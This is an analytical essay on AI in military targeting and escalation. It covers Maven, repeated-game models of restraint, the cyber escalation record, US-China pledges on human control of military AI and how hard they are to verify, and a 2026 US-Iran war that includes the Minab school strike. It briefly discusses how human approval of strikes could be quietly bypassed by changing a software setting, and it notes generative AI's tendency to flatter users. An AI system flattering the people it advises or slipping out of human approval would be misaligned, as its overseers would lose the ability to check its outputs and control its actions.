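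The military also did not reliably learn from its mistakes. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had admitted to only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of strikes in Somalia, a woman and a child killed near El Buur in April 2018. The Pulitzer Center (2023) helped make public a Pentagon investigation that found the El Buur strike had followed standard procedures. Airwars counts at least 79 deaths in two years, and reviewers who hear of only two have little chance of discovering which of their approvals were wrong.

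Maven's contribution is clearer in the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Shabibi writes that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, the driver, later told NPR that he had been on his way home from work with two friends. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim. A person did approve the attack, but during a raid, while most of the surveillance aircraft were watching a compound 300 metres away.

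### Two operations that people stopped

On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump approved strikes on three Iranian sites that night and then called them off. He wrote the next day that he had asked how many people would die, that a general had answered 150, and that he had stopped the attack ten minutes before it was due. He considered that many deaths disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. American forces reportedly went ahead with a cyberattack on Iranian military computers.

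Trump had time, because about a day passed between the loss of the drone and the planned strike. He also had complete authority, and no superior to punish him for changing his mind. The casualty figure may have come from outside the usual process. John Bolton, his national security adviser, who favoured the strike, wrote in his memoir that a White House lawyer brought the figure to Trump shortly before the strike was due.

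Suppose the president had signed an order in advance to hit the three sites whenever Iran shot down an American drone, and software had carried it out within five minutes. The casualty estimate would have been the same, but nobody would have asked for it that evening. Time was clearly necessary to stop the strike, but it wasn't enough by itself, since planners had most of a day and the decisive question about casualties still came up at the end of it.

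In October 2011, the *New York Times* reported that the Obama administration had considered opening that year's air campaign in Libya with a cyberattack on the Libyan government's air defences. Officials worried that this would set a precedent for Russia and China. They could not agree on whether the president needed to inform Congress, and they doubted that the attack could be prepared at such short notice. They dropped the idea and used aircraft and missiles instead.

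So officials held back partly because the weapon was slow to prepare. An AI agent that could have mapped the Libyan network in an afternoon would have removed that objection and left less time to argue about the other two. The cancellation also did not spare the air defences. Officials rejected this method of attack because of what other countries might learn from it, but they then used a different method to destroy much the same targets.

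People can sometimes reject a machine's warning quickly. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a false alarm because he reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than the five missiles on his screen, and ground radar had not confirmed them. His case suggests that a few minutes can be enough for someone with a second source and a strong idea of what a real attack would look like. His superiors later reprimanded him for not keeping his log properly, which may have discouraged other officers from doing the same as he did.

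### Reviewing a target and reviewing an operation

Suppose the colonel's side finds 40 launchers in one night. A reviewer confirms from two independent sources that each is a launcher, that striking it is lawful and that no civilians are nearby. All 40 approvals are correct. By morning the enemy has lost half its missile force, and its leaders decide to fire the rest while they can.

The reviewers made no mistakes. The twentieth launcher looked just like the first, and nothing on their screens showed that attacking it would bring the total past the enemy's threshold. Catching more errors would not have helped, because each target was acceptable on its own.

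Official assurances about human control often concern single targets. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions on "what to shoot and what not to shoot and when to shoot". An army could keep that promise for every one of the 40 launchers without anyone considering whether it should destroy the enemy's missile force at all.

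Probasco and colleagues recall King Croesus, who asked an oracle whether to attack the Persians. It told him he would destroy a great empire, and he attacked and destroyed his own. An officer who asks a targeting system whether an object is a launcher may likewise get a correct answer that doesn't tell her whether to go ahead.

In principle, AI should make it easier to review an operation as a whole. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes how, in a perfect world, software takes over the tactical detail and leaves people more time for strategic choices. For example, ten officers working ten-hour shifts can spend six minutes on each of 1,000 targets. If two of them spent their shifts on the whole operation instead, they would have 20 hours between them, and the other eight would still have 4 minutes and 48 seconds for each target.

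To review whether the strikes should continue at all, the two officers would need different information: how many launchers their side had already destroyed, what the enemy's leaders had said and done since midnight, and whether a ceasefire offer had arrived. They would also need the authority to halt the whole list and an agreed point at which to use it. For instance, the general could tell them to stop after every ten launchers and resume only once someone had looked at how the enemy was reacting.

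It would be hard to tell whether the two officers were good at deciding when to halt strikes. Investigators can sometimes establish that a strike hit a lorry and not a launcher, but if the officers halt the strikes after 20 launchers and the war stays limited, nobody can show that destroying the next 20 would have widened it. Anyone who wanted those launchers destroyed will see the halt as a missed opportunity, so the general may have to protect the officers from blame even more than he protects the colonel.

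## Whether restraint is returned or exploited

If the two officers halt the strikes after 20 launchers, the enemy could hold its own fire in return or use the pause to move its remaining missiles into the woods. Whether the halt looks wise or foolish depends on the enemy's response, but the officers have to order it before they know what that response will be.

### When restraint can last

Game theorists usually study this problem with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both sides choose at the same time whether to attack or hold back. The general's payoffs might be as follows, with the enemy's a mirror image:

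| | Enemy holds back | Enemy attacks |
|---|---|---|
| General holds back | 3 | 0 |
| General attacks | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, the general does better by attacking, whether the enemy attacks or holds back. The enemy reasons the same way, so both attack and each gets a payoff of 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

Repetition helps because each side can punish the other later. Say the general will hold back until the enemy attacks, and will then attack in every round for ever. Let δ be the weight that the enemy's leaders give to the next round compared with this one. If they always hold back, they get 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). If they attack now, they get 5 once and 1 in every later round. Holding back is at least as good when:

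3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), so δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

The weight leaders give to the future depends on their patience and on how likely another round is. If they think there is a 60 percent chance that the war will end tonight, they can't give tomorrow a weight above 0.4, so the threat of later retaliation no longer restrains them. GPT-5.2 behaved roughly like this in Payne's games with deadlines.

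AI could also make it more tempting to attack an enemy who is holding back. If better targeting raised the payoff of a surprise attack from 5 to 9, the threshold would rise to (9 − 3)/(9 − 1), or 0.75.

Patience doesn't guarantee restraint either. If each side expects the other to attack in every round, attacking is the best reply however much both care about the future. *Would a ‘Cyber Warrior’ Protect Us?* reaches a more pessimistic result using two models in which states discover software flaws. A state can report a flaw to the manufacturer, which protects everyone, or keep it for an attack and remain exposed itself. In both models, at least one state has an incentive to act aggressively.

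### Accidents and misread signals

Permanent retaliation works badly when signals are unreliable. If each round has a 5 percent chance that one side attacks by accident or misreads the other, the chance of 20 rounds without an error is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. After the first error, both sides attack forever, though neither wanted to.

Tit-for-tat is milder. A side that follows it holds back at first and then copies the other side's last move. It won an experiment that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in 1980, but it also copes poorly with errors. Suppose the general's software mistakes a quiet night for an attack. He attacks the next night, and the enemy copies him the night after. That same night he holds back, because he saw the enemy do nothing the night before. The two sides then take turns attacking until another error interrupts them.

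Forgiveness can end a cycle of retaliation. If each side ignores one apparent attack in three, chosen at random, a single misreading leads on average to two retaliatory attacks before one side chooses not to respond.

| Strategy of both sides | After one misreading | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent retaliation | Both attack for ever | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | They take turns attacking | 2.5 |
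| Tit-for-tat, ignoring one attack in three | They soon return to restraint | Back to 3 |

The general can forgive at most about one apparent attack in three without giving the enemy a reason to attack. An enemy who attacks once and then behaves gains 2. If the general forgives with probability f, he retaliates with probability 1 − f, and the enemy loses 3 when he does. The enemy therefore benefits from attacking when 2 is greater than 3(1 − f), that is, when f is above one third. This limit stays the same if the general's software gets worse. With nine false alarms for every real attack, he would like to ignore most alarms, but an enemy who knew that could attack almost freely, so he would have to fix the software.

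Contrition can work too. If the general knows that his agent attacked by mistake, he can accept one retaliatory strike without answering it, and the exchange ends there. But this only helps with accidents. It doesn't help when the adversary mistakes inaction for an attack, because the side that held back doesn't know it has anything to apologise for.

Healey and Snyder think that real rivals misread each other more deeply than a simple game allows, because each considers its own moves acceptable and the other's treacherous. According to American intelligence agencies, Vladimir Putin interfered in the 2016 US election partly to retaliate for the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore wealth, and the Olympic doping scandal, both of which he saw as American operations to defame Russia. Washington saw the interference as an unprovoked attack.

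A government can also undermine its own signals. The American military might treat a Chinese intrusion as ordinary spying and not respond, but if the Justice Department indicts the hackers, Beijing would see no restraint. Something similar may have happened with Iran in 2019. Three months after Trump called off strikes on Iran, drones and missiles hit Saudi oil plants. Washington blamed Iran, which denied it. Iran's leaders may not have thought that the United States was holding back, because Iran was under severe American sanctions throughout and had reportedly suffered a cyberattack in place of the strikes. That weakens the sequence as evidence that restraint invites attack.

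### Why AI makes restraint hard to see

A government can show restraint by leaving its bombers on the ground, where the other side's satellites can count them. Restraint in an AI-enabled operation is harder to see because it often consists of a line of software or a decision in a headquarters. The enemy can't see the 200-metre rule in the colonel's order. It also can't tell whether she approved a strike or let the ninety seconds run out, because the drone does the same thing in both cases.

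It has to infer restraint from what doesn't happen, which is slow. Suppose the enemy's leaders think it equally likely that the general is holding his cyber agents back and that he uses them whenever he can. Even in the second case they would notice no attack in 80 percent of months, because many agents fail or stay hidden. After one quiet month, the probability that he is holding back should be:

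0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.56

After six quiet months it is about 79 percent. By then the crisis may be over.

A limited attack is also ambiguous. After the general blinds the border radars, enemy engineers discover that his agent could have reached the whole network. He may have spared the rest on purpose, or the agent may have failed halfway. His access to the whole network also looks like preparation for a larger attack.

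Restraint is even harder to see when an operation never starts. In 2011, American officials decided against a cyberattack on Libya's air defences, partly to avoid setting a precedent for Russia and China. Those governments could hardly have followed the American example before the *New York Times* reported it, about seven months after the air campaign began. Secret restraint still avoids the damage an attack would have done, but an adversary has no reason to reciprocate restraint it hasn't noticed.

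### What the cyber record shows

Cyberspace offers the longest record of rivals attacking each other without going to war. In September and October 2026, two groups of scholars debated what that record shows about persistent engagement, the theory that constant cyber operations can teach rivals each other's limits.

Healey and Snyder find no fall in the number or severity of attacks by states in the eight years since US Cyber Command adopted the approach, and they think the consequences of cyber campaigns keep getting worse. They also note that the command's leaders, in statements to Congress, list dozens of activities but no adversary who backed down. They allow that some successes may be secret, but tactical successes are not the stability the theory promised. Healey had asked in 2018 how long success would take and how anyone would recognise failure. Without such criteria, the command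 can always say it needs to be a little more aggressive.

Harknett, Fischerkeller and Goldman replied in October that critique can make the theory more precise, and pointed to its influence, which now extends to agencies outside the military. Their stronger evidence is how states have behaved, since influence doesn't show that the theory works. In Lawfare in 2019, Fischerkeller and Harknett called their "agreed competition" short of war at the very least a description of reality.

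Both descriptions could be accurate, since rivals might steal more every year without ever coming close to war. Neither the number of attacks nor the absence of war is enough on its own to show what persistent engagement contributed. Attacks might have risen faster without it, and war might have been avoided anyway, as it was before 2018. RUSI's *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* finds it similarly unclear whether deterrence has made attacks less frequent or less severe.

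Healey and Snyder's best counterexample is the fall in Chinese commercial spying during the 2010s. In 2013 President Obama's national security adviser, Tom Donilon, warned that the thefts threatened the whole US-China relationship. China later cut them drastically, according to American officials and the security company FireEye. Washington was applying pressure, so this was not a case of China returning restraint, but it does suggest that a rival may respond to something other than a cyberattack.

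*The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), a Cato Institute paper by Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen, examines 272 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Of these, 148 were espionage, 89 were disruption and 35 degraded the target's systems. Few drew a response in cyberspace. Valeriano and Jensen conclude that attacks neither provoke further attacks nor deter them, and they recommend restraint. The paper also cites President Trump's complaint to his homeland security adviser, reported by the journalist Bob Woodward, that "you and your cyber" would get him into a war, a fear that was probably exaggerated given this record.

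A lack of visible retaliation isn't always a sign of restraint. When Chinese hackers stole the records of 21.5 million people from the US government's personnel office, the American response was mild, and the director of national intelligence said that the United States would have done the same given the chance. Victims may also retaliate secretly or never find the intruder, and a dataset built from public reports would not show either.

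The general's planned attack would belong to the smallest group, the 35 operations that degraded something. Even if none of them had led to wide escalation, 35 cases would be too few to show that his risk is below the 2.8 percent he needs for a full launch.

More recent work mostly supports the optimists. According to an Atlantic Council article, wargames, statistical studies, surveys and case studies provide little evidence that cyber operations cause escalation. Such operations may even calm a crisis, because they are less violent than bombing and a government can pretend not to know who was responsible. *The Digital Security Equilibrium*, from the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford, likewise finds that an uneasy peace has broadly held, though the North Korean and Russian attacks of 2017 caused more than $10 billion of damage. It also asks whether AI will upset that peace.

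Most of this evidence comes from periods when the rivals weren't on the edge of war. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, argue that the effect of a cyber operation depends on the circumstances. In calm times, it can release pressure by giving leaders an option short of force. In an acute crisis, when war already seems likely, leaders are tempted to use their cyber weapons early because such weapons work best by surprise. Healey and a co-author wrote in *War on the Rocks* in 2025 that people who doubt that cyber conflict escalates rely on history, while those who worry about escalation look at the structure of cyberspace and expect the future to be worse. The general, who is already at war, should trust the peacetime record less than a diplomat might.

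### Losing a drone and losing a crew

If RAND is right that governments have less reason to avenge a drone than a crew, armies could contain a conflict by sending drones instead of people. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, tested this in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He put military officers and other national security professionals through simulated crises in which an adversary shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. Those who lost a drone generally responded with less force. He calls this "remote-controlled restraint" and attributes it to both calculation and emotion. A survey experiment and case studies supported the result.

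In real incidents, states have often responded less forcefully to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. Turkey shot down a drone near its border with Syria in October 2015, and little happened. American officials thought the drone was Russian, though Russia denied this. The next month Turkey shot down a crewed Russian bomber, and Russia imposed sanctions and moved advanced air defences into Syria. In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck an American drone over the Black Sea, and the United States protested and resumed its flights.

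But the games tested only how officers respond to losing an aircraft, not to being attacked by one. If the colonel's drone destroys the launcher, the enemy loses the soldiers inside it. Nothing in the experiment suggests that their government would mind those deaths less because the attacker had no pilot at risk. It might even resent the attacker for killing its people from safety.

When losses matter less, both sides may also take more risks. Suppose losing a crewed aircraft has a 20 percent chance of widening the war and losing a drone has a 4 percent chance. If the army flies six times as many missions with drones and loses aircraft on the same share of them, the expected number of escalations rises by a fifth. The enemy may also shoot more readily, as the Chinese players did in RAND's game, until it hits something the other side won't overlook.

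### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have made a few promises that could, in principle, let each see the other's restraint. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was narrow and probably easy to make, since neither leader is likely to have wanted a machine to make that decision.

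At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The White House promised the next exchange by November, and the Chinese government said it would be in November.

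The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese account was vaguer. In the passage from the state news agency Xinhua quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control but did not mention military decisions. Neither government seems to have announced a separate session of the dialogue that month. By the end of November, neither had explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

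Even the American version leaves a lot open to interpretation. The colonel's overnight order would arguably satisfy it because a human signed the order, even though software chose the targets and timing. A strike on one launcher probably isn't a "major" operation, but forty such strikes in one night might be.

The incident channel could do more good, because it addresses the errors that make tit-for-tat fail. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that a likely reason for a call is an AI agent breaking into systems in the other country. Both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and assign technical staff. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution adds that both leaders should quickly be told of any incident that affects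 nuclear command systems.

The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who calls the hotline a possible step in the right direction but doubts that either side could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

The general's side might be more convincing if it handed over the stray agent's code, the addresses of the servers controlling it and a list of the machines it had entered, so that the enemy could remove the agent within hours. A deliberate attacker would be reluctant to share this information, but so would an honest military, because the code would reveal how it breaks into networks. Triolo thinks the channel's durability depends on how well the two countries protect sensitive information.

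### The problem of verification

The incident channel deals with mistakes. A promise to keep people in charge of attacks also has to survive the suspicion that the other side is cheating. In the repeated game, it matters how long cheating goes unnoticed. If one side can exploit the other for k rounds before retaliation begins, it gets 5 in each of those rounds and 1 afterwards, and the condition for restraint becomes:

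δᵏ ≥ 0.5

If each side values each month at 0.9 times the month before, restraint survives when the victim would discover cheating and retaliate after six months, but not after seven. Better inspection therefore helps sustain restraint in much the same way as greater patience, because it shortens the delay before retaliation.

Nuclear inspectors have been able to check compliance by measuring weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only the SS-20, so experts built a detector that could tell them apart by the neutrons from their warheads, without opening anything.

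No comparable instrument exists for AI. Researchers are trying to predict what a neural network will do by examining its internal workings, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept. Private companies also lead AI development, whereas governments built the nuclear weapons they later limited. And the technology may change before diplomats finish a treaty.

A rule that a person must approve each strike would be especially hard to check. An inspector could watch the colonel approve every target on Monday, and on Tuesday an engineer could change one setting so that the same screens and drones ran without her. Rebuilding a dismantled missile takes long enough for the other side to notice and respond, but a force could restore full autonomy just before an attack and would have no need to cheat until then. The inspector would also learn how the targeting software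 works, which is one reason neither army would let him in.

Governments can more easily verify limits on things that satellites can count, such as armed drones within range of a border. Such a limit wouldn't prove that anyone was supervising the drones, but it would cap the damage they could do if nobody was. Governments could also use confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without requiring either side to give up weapons. Bessent has said he expects the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such exchanges can't detect cheating, but they might help each army make fewer mistakes that the other could take for an attack.

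## The 2026 war with Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran from the air, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. American forces used the Maven Smart System to help choose their targets. Nine months later Iran was still fighting, and few ships were getting through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf.

### What American leaders expected

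President Trump made part of his case for war in his State of the Union address in February, saying that Iran had restarted its nuclear programme and was developing missiles that could reach the United States. He had earlier called the programme "obliterated", and such missiles were years away according to American intelligence reports. His administration also spoke at different times of changing the regime. These statements concerned the threat and the aims of a war, and they give little evidence of how officials thought Iran would respond.

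*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Pentagon officials looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. This plan applied the argument for acting early and fast to a whole country.

Planners expected some retaliation, and before the war commanders spread out the American forces in the region that Iran might target. But the events of June 2025 may have encouraged them to expect a short exchange. The United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month, during a twelve-day war between Israel and Iran, and a ceasefire soon followed. Iran's leaders had much less reason to settle quickly in 2026 because the opening strikes were killing them.

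Trump had time to call off the attack, as he did with another in 2019, so machine speed did not force his decision. The military build-up took weeks, and Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced the first strikes about ten hours after his final order. No prewar American estimate of Iran's likely response seems to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether officials warned him about the strait and he went ahead anyway, or whether nobody warned him clearly.

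### What the software did and who approved targets

The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by Air Force Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan, describes Maven as the centre of the American targeting effort, with Anthropic's Claude as "an additional reasoning layer" inside it.

That phrase could cover anything from summarising intelligence reports to recommending which targets to strike first. A model that summarises reports can mislead an officer by leaving out an uncertainty, and one that ranks targets also influences which ones she looks at. No public account seems to link Claude to the choice of a particular target.

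Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg described a smaller gain in preparing lists of proposed targets. This had taken staff hours in past conflicts, and Maven reduced much of the work to several minutes. Faster warnings also protected American crews. Brennan reports that, according to the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, warnings about Iranian threats now reached cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes.

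Humans were still involved, and Maven was used between the first intelligence reports and the later reviews. But Hegseth had dismantled most of the units that work to reduce civilian harm. According to the Los Angeles Times, he cut their staff by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20, and Central Command's own team shrank from ten people to one.

### How many targets

Sources give broadly consistent strike figures but disagree about how long the campaign took to reach 13,000 targets. O'Connor (2026), in the Newsweek analysis *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, says one month, while the Washington Institute, citing Central Command, says 38 days. Sources often compare the campaign's first four days with the first six months of the American-led campaign against Islamic State, which began in 2014.

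| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, first 24 hours | More than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Iran, first four days | More than 2,000 | 500 |
| Iran, first month (Newsweek) | About 13,000 | 430 |
| Iran, first 38 days (Washington Institute) | More than 13,000 | 340 |
| Islamic State, first six months | Roughly 2,000 | 11 |

After the first day, the pace seems to have settled at between 300 and 450 targets a day. It is less clear who carried out the strikes. O'Connor attributes the first day's total to a joint American and Israeli attack, while Brennan attributes the same number to American forces alone.

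The comparison with Islamic State makes the software look more important than it may have been. Iran had bases, radars and factories that analysts had been mapping for decades, whereas Islamic State had few fixed installations and its fighters hid among civilians. The United States had also assembled its largest force in the region since 2003 before attacking Iran. Even without AI, the rate would have been far higher than 11 a day. The figures also don't show how many of the targets came from Maven, or how many of its proposals people rejected.

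### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The death toll varies by source. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the local prosecutor's count of 156, which includes 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents and a teacher's unborn child. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Iranian state television puts the number at 168, according to Press TV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026). Newsweek describes the school as all-girls, but the prosecutor's list has 73 boys and 47 girls.

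Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the Minab school strike, according to Bloomberg. The Trump administration at first tried to blame Iran. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts then identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have.

The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017, walls separated it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Guard facility. Planners entered the site into Maven with that label, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

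The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, citing a New York Times report, adds that targeting officials used roughly seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image. Either the officials' imagery was older than reported or they failed to recognise what it showed. Newer imagery would have solved the problem only in the first case.

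Anonymous officials told Bloomberg that investigators had concluded over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the error.

The investigators' reported finding is about how people used the software. Nobody has shown publicly that Maven or Claude misidentified the building, and the wrong label in the database was years old. An army using paper lists drawn from the same database could have hit the school too. AI may still have made the mistake harder to catch, because staff who thought the software was checking for stale records had less reason to check the records themselves. The order for an overwhelming first day also left them less time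 to check.

After the strike, Palantir gave Maven a function that checks the intelligence behind a target for anything that should disqualify it. Someone familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. Whether the function would have saved the school depends partly on whether it could have read the analyst's note in the separate system. A civilian-harm team might also have spotted the playground, but nobody from such a team reviewed the site. These reviews had become routine but were not mandatory.

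In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in Minab and in Lamerd, where a strike the same day killed 22 people. The mission said the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. Its finding, reported in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, is not binding. A White House spokeswoman replied that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

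The Pentagon had not published its own investigation by late November, although officials had for months described it as nearly complete. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections, while the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. A House bill would require the Pentagon to send a committee the final report within 30 days of completing it, so the Pentagon could postpone the deadline by leaving the report unfinished.

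Another intelligence failure could have drawn in China. CNN reported in September that AI-generated intelligence had led American officials to believe, wrongly, that a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Wattan News Agency's *هكذا خذل الذكاء الاصطناعي حرب ترمب على إيران*, an Arabic summary of the Newsweek analysis, says the mistake was discovered only after forces had moved to compel an inspection of the ship. One of CNN's sources said the incident nearly started a war. If the account is right, choosing to inspect the ship rather than strike it left time to discover the error.

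### How Iran responded

Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, at American bases and at the Gulf states that hosted them. An Army report quoted in CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* calls the attack on the bases "the most intense sustained aerial attack targeting US Forces since World War II". Iran had a decentralised strategy for such a war, which may have worked much like pre-delegation. Its forces kept firing after the opening strikes killed the supreme leader and several other officials.

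The deadliest strike on American soldiers in the war hit Port Shuaiba, a commercial port in Kuwait. Commanders had moved an operations centre there from an Army base before the war. The Army had assessed that the port's commercial role would deter Iran from attacking it, according to The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). But soldiers there told CBS News that they had seen American intelligence that placed the site on an Iranian target list.

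Soldiers also said in sworn statements that the Army had turned down requests for a counter-drone system. One was told that it was "not a priority" for the site, according to WSOC-TV's *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding that it made 'every effort'*. The night before the attack, soldiers watched small drones hover over the port. On 1 March, a loudspeaker announced the all-clear at about 9:38 a.m. About 20 minutes later, a drone that no radar had detected came through the roof, killing six soldiers and wounding 35. The Army concluded that it had made every effort to protect them. None of these accounts attributes the prediction to AI, and better targeting software would not have given the port a counter-drone system.

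Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about 20 percent of the world's energy shipments. It could do this with mines, drones and threats to shipping even after losing many of its larger weapons. The closure caused the largest disruption to oil supplies on record and raised prices around the world.

The two sides agreed a two-week ceasefire on 8 April, but talks in Pakistan failed within days and the United States began a naval blockade of Iranian ports. In June, American forces launched new strikes as talks faltered again. Iran's military command replied that it would target any ship in the strait, according to The Straits Times' *Iran announces Strait of Hormuz closure after US launches new strikes* (2026). On 17 June the governments signed a memorandum to end the war and lift both blockades. The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July after Iran attacked commercial ships, and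 the American blockade resumed six days later.

The war had cost the Pentagon an estimated $48.3 billion by November. According to O'Connor, Trump and Vice President JD Vance acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to their party's defeat in that month's elections.

On 1 December, Trump said that he no longer needed an agreement and would keep the blockade for as long as necessary. Iran's chief negotiator, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, said Iran would not reopen the strait until the blockade ended, and that if Iran could not export oil from the Gulf, nobody would. CBS News' *Iran vows to break stalemate in 9-month war* reports both statements. The Times of Israel's *Iran reports multiple tankers catching fire since yesterday after hitting mines* reports the Revolutionary Guards' claim that five tankers struck mines the same day. The two governments are now close to the permanent retaliation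 modeled in the repeated game.

UN secretary-general António Guterres called the American decision to attack a "clear miscalculation" in The National's *US decision to attack Iran a 'clear miscalculation', says Guterres* (2026). He also condemned Iran's bombing of its neighbours and expected the impasse to last.

### Competing explanations

Cooper says American forces achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to project power beyond its borders. He may be right that Iran could do less damage in April than in February, but a country that has lost most of its navy can still mine a strait. Turse (2026), in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives*, judged the war by the president's stated goals and found in June that none had been achieved.

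Many critics accept that the software worked and blame the strategy. Former officials told Newsweek that the AI-supported systems largely performed as programmed. Marcus's *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations* quotes a diplomat who thought that Washington had underestimated Iran's resilience and failed to anticipate its countermoves. Marcus blames generative AI's weak understanding of the world and its tendency to flatter users. His explanation depends on American leaders having used generative AI for strategy, which he only presumes.

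Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Targeting systems produce as many possible targets as they can, but they don't assess whether hitting more of them will win the war. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the list of designated targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, while Iran could still attack shipping.

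That episode supports Feldstein's point about counting targets, but it makes AI look less important. O'Connor notes that General Curtis LeMay made similar remarks about targets in Korea, as Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld did about targets in Afghanistan. Commanders evidently ran out of targets before winning even without AI, so AI may only have made this happen sooner.

Perhaps the war would have gone much the same way without AI. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, regards it as another failure of strategic air power, this time with AI's help. The United States ran a huge air campaign against Iraq in 2003 with a targeting staff of more than 2,000. It could presumably have assembled a large staff again for this war, but Iran would still have held the strait.

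The administration demanded an overwhelming assault in late February. Without Maven, staff might have answered that they could not prepare 1,000 targets in time, and Trump would have had to choose between a smaller attack and a delay. Slow preparation had helped stop a planned cyberattack on Libya in 2011. A delay might only have postponed the same war, but it might also have given someone time to ask what would happen to the Strait of Hormuz or to recheck a building in Minab.

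Brennan proposes training human analysts to know when to question a machine's recommendation. This would help most with errors like the one in Minab, and less with the decision to go to war, which analysts have no say in. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, puts more weight on checking results afterwards. Without that, he told Newsweek, a military can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

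There is no second war with Iran, fought without AI, to compare with this one. To see how little a single outcome proves, suppose someone begins by thinking it equally likely that fast targeting makes leaders overconfident and that it doesn't. Suppose also that an attack on Iran had a 60 percent chance of ending in a costly stalemate if leaders were overconfident in this way, and a 40 percent chance otherwise. After the stalemate, the probability of the first view should be:

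(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

These numbers are invented, but any plausible ones would leave a lot of doubt, since attacks on large countries often go badly for other reasons. Government records could resolve more of that doubt than the outcome does. Prewar estimates of Iran's response would show whether officials foresaw the closure of the strait, and notes of the February meetings might show whether Maven's speed made the attack seem safer. Maven's logs could show how many of its recommended targets people rejected.

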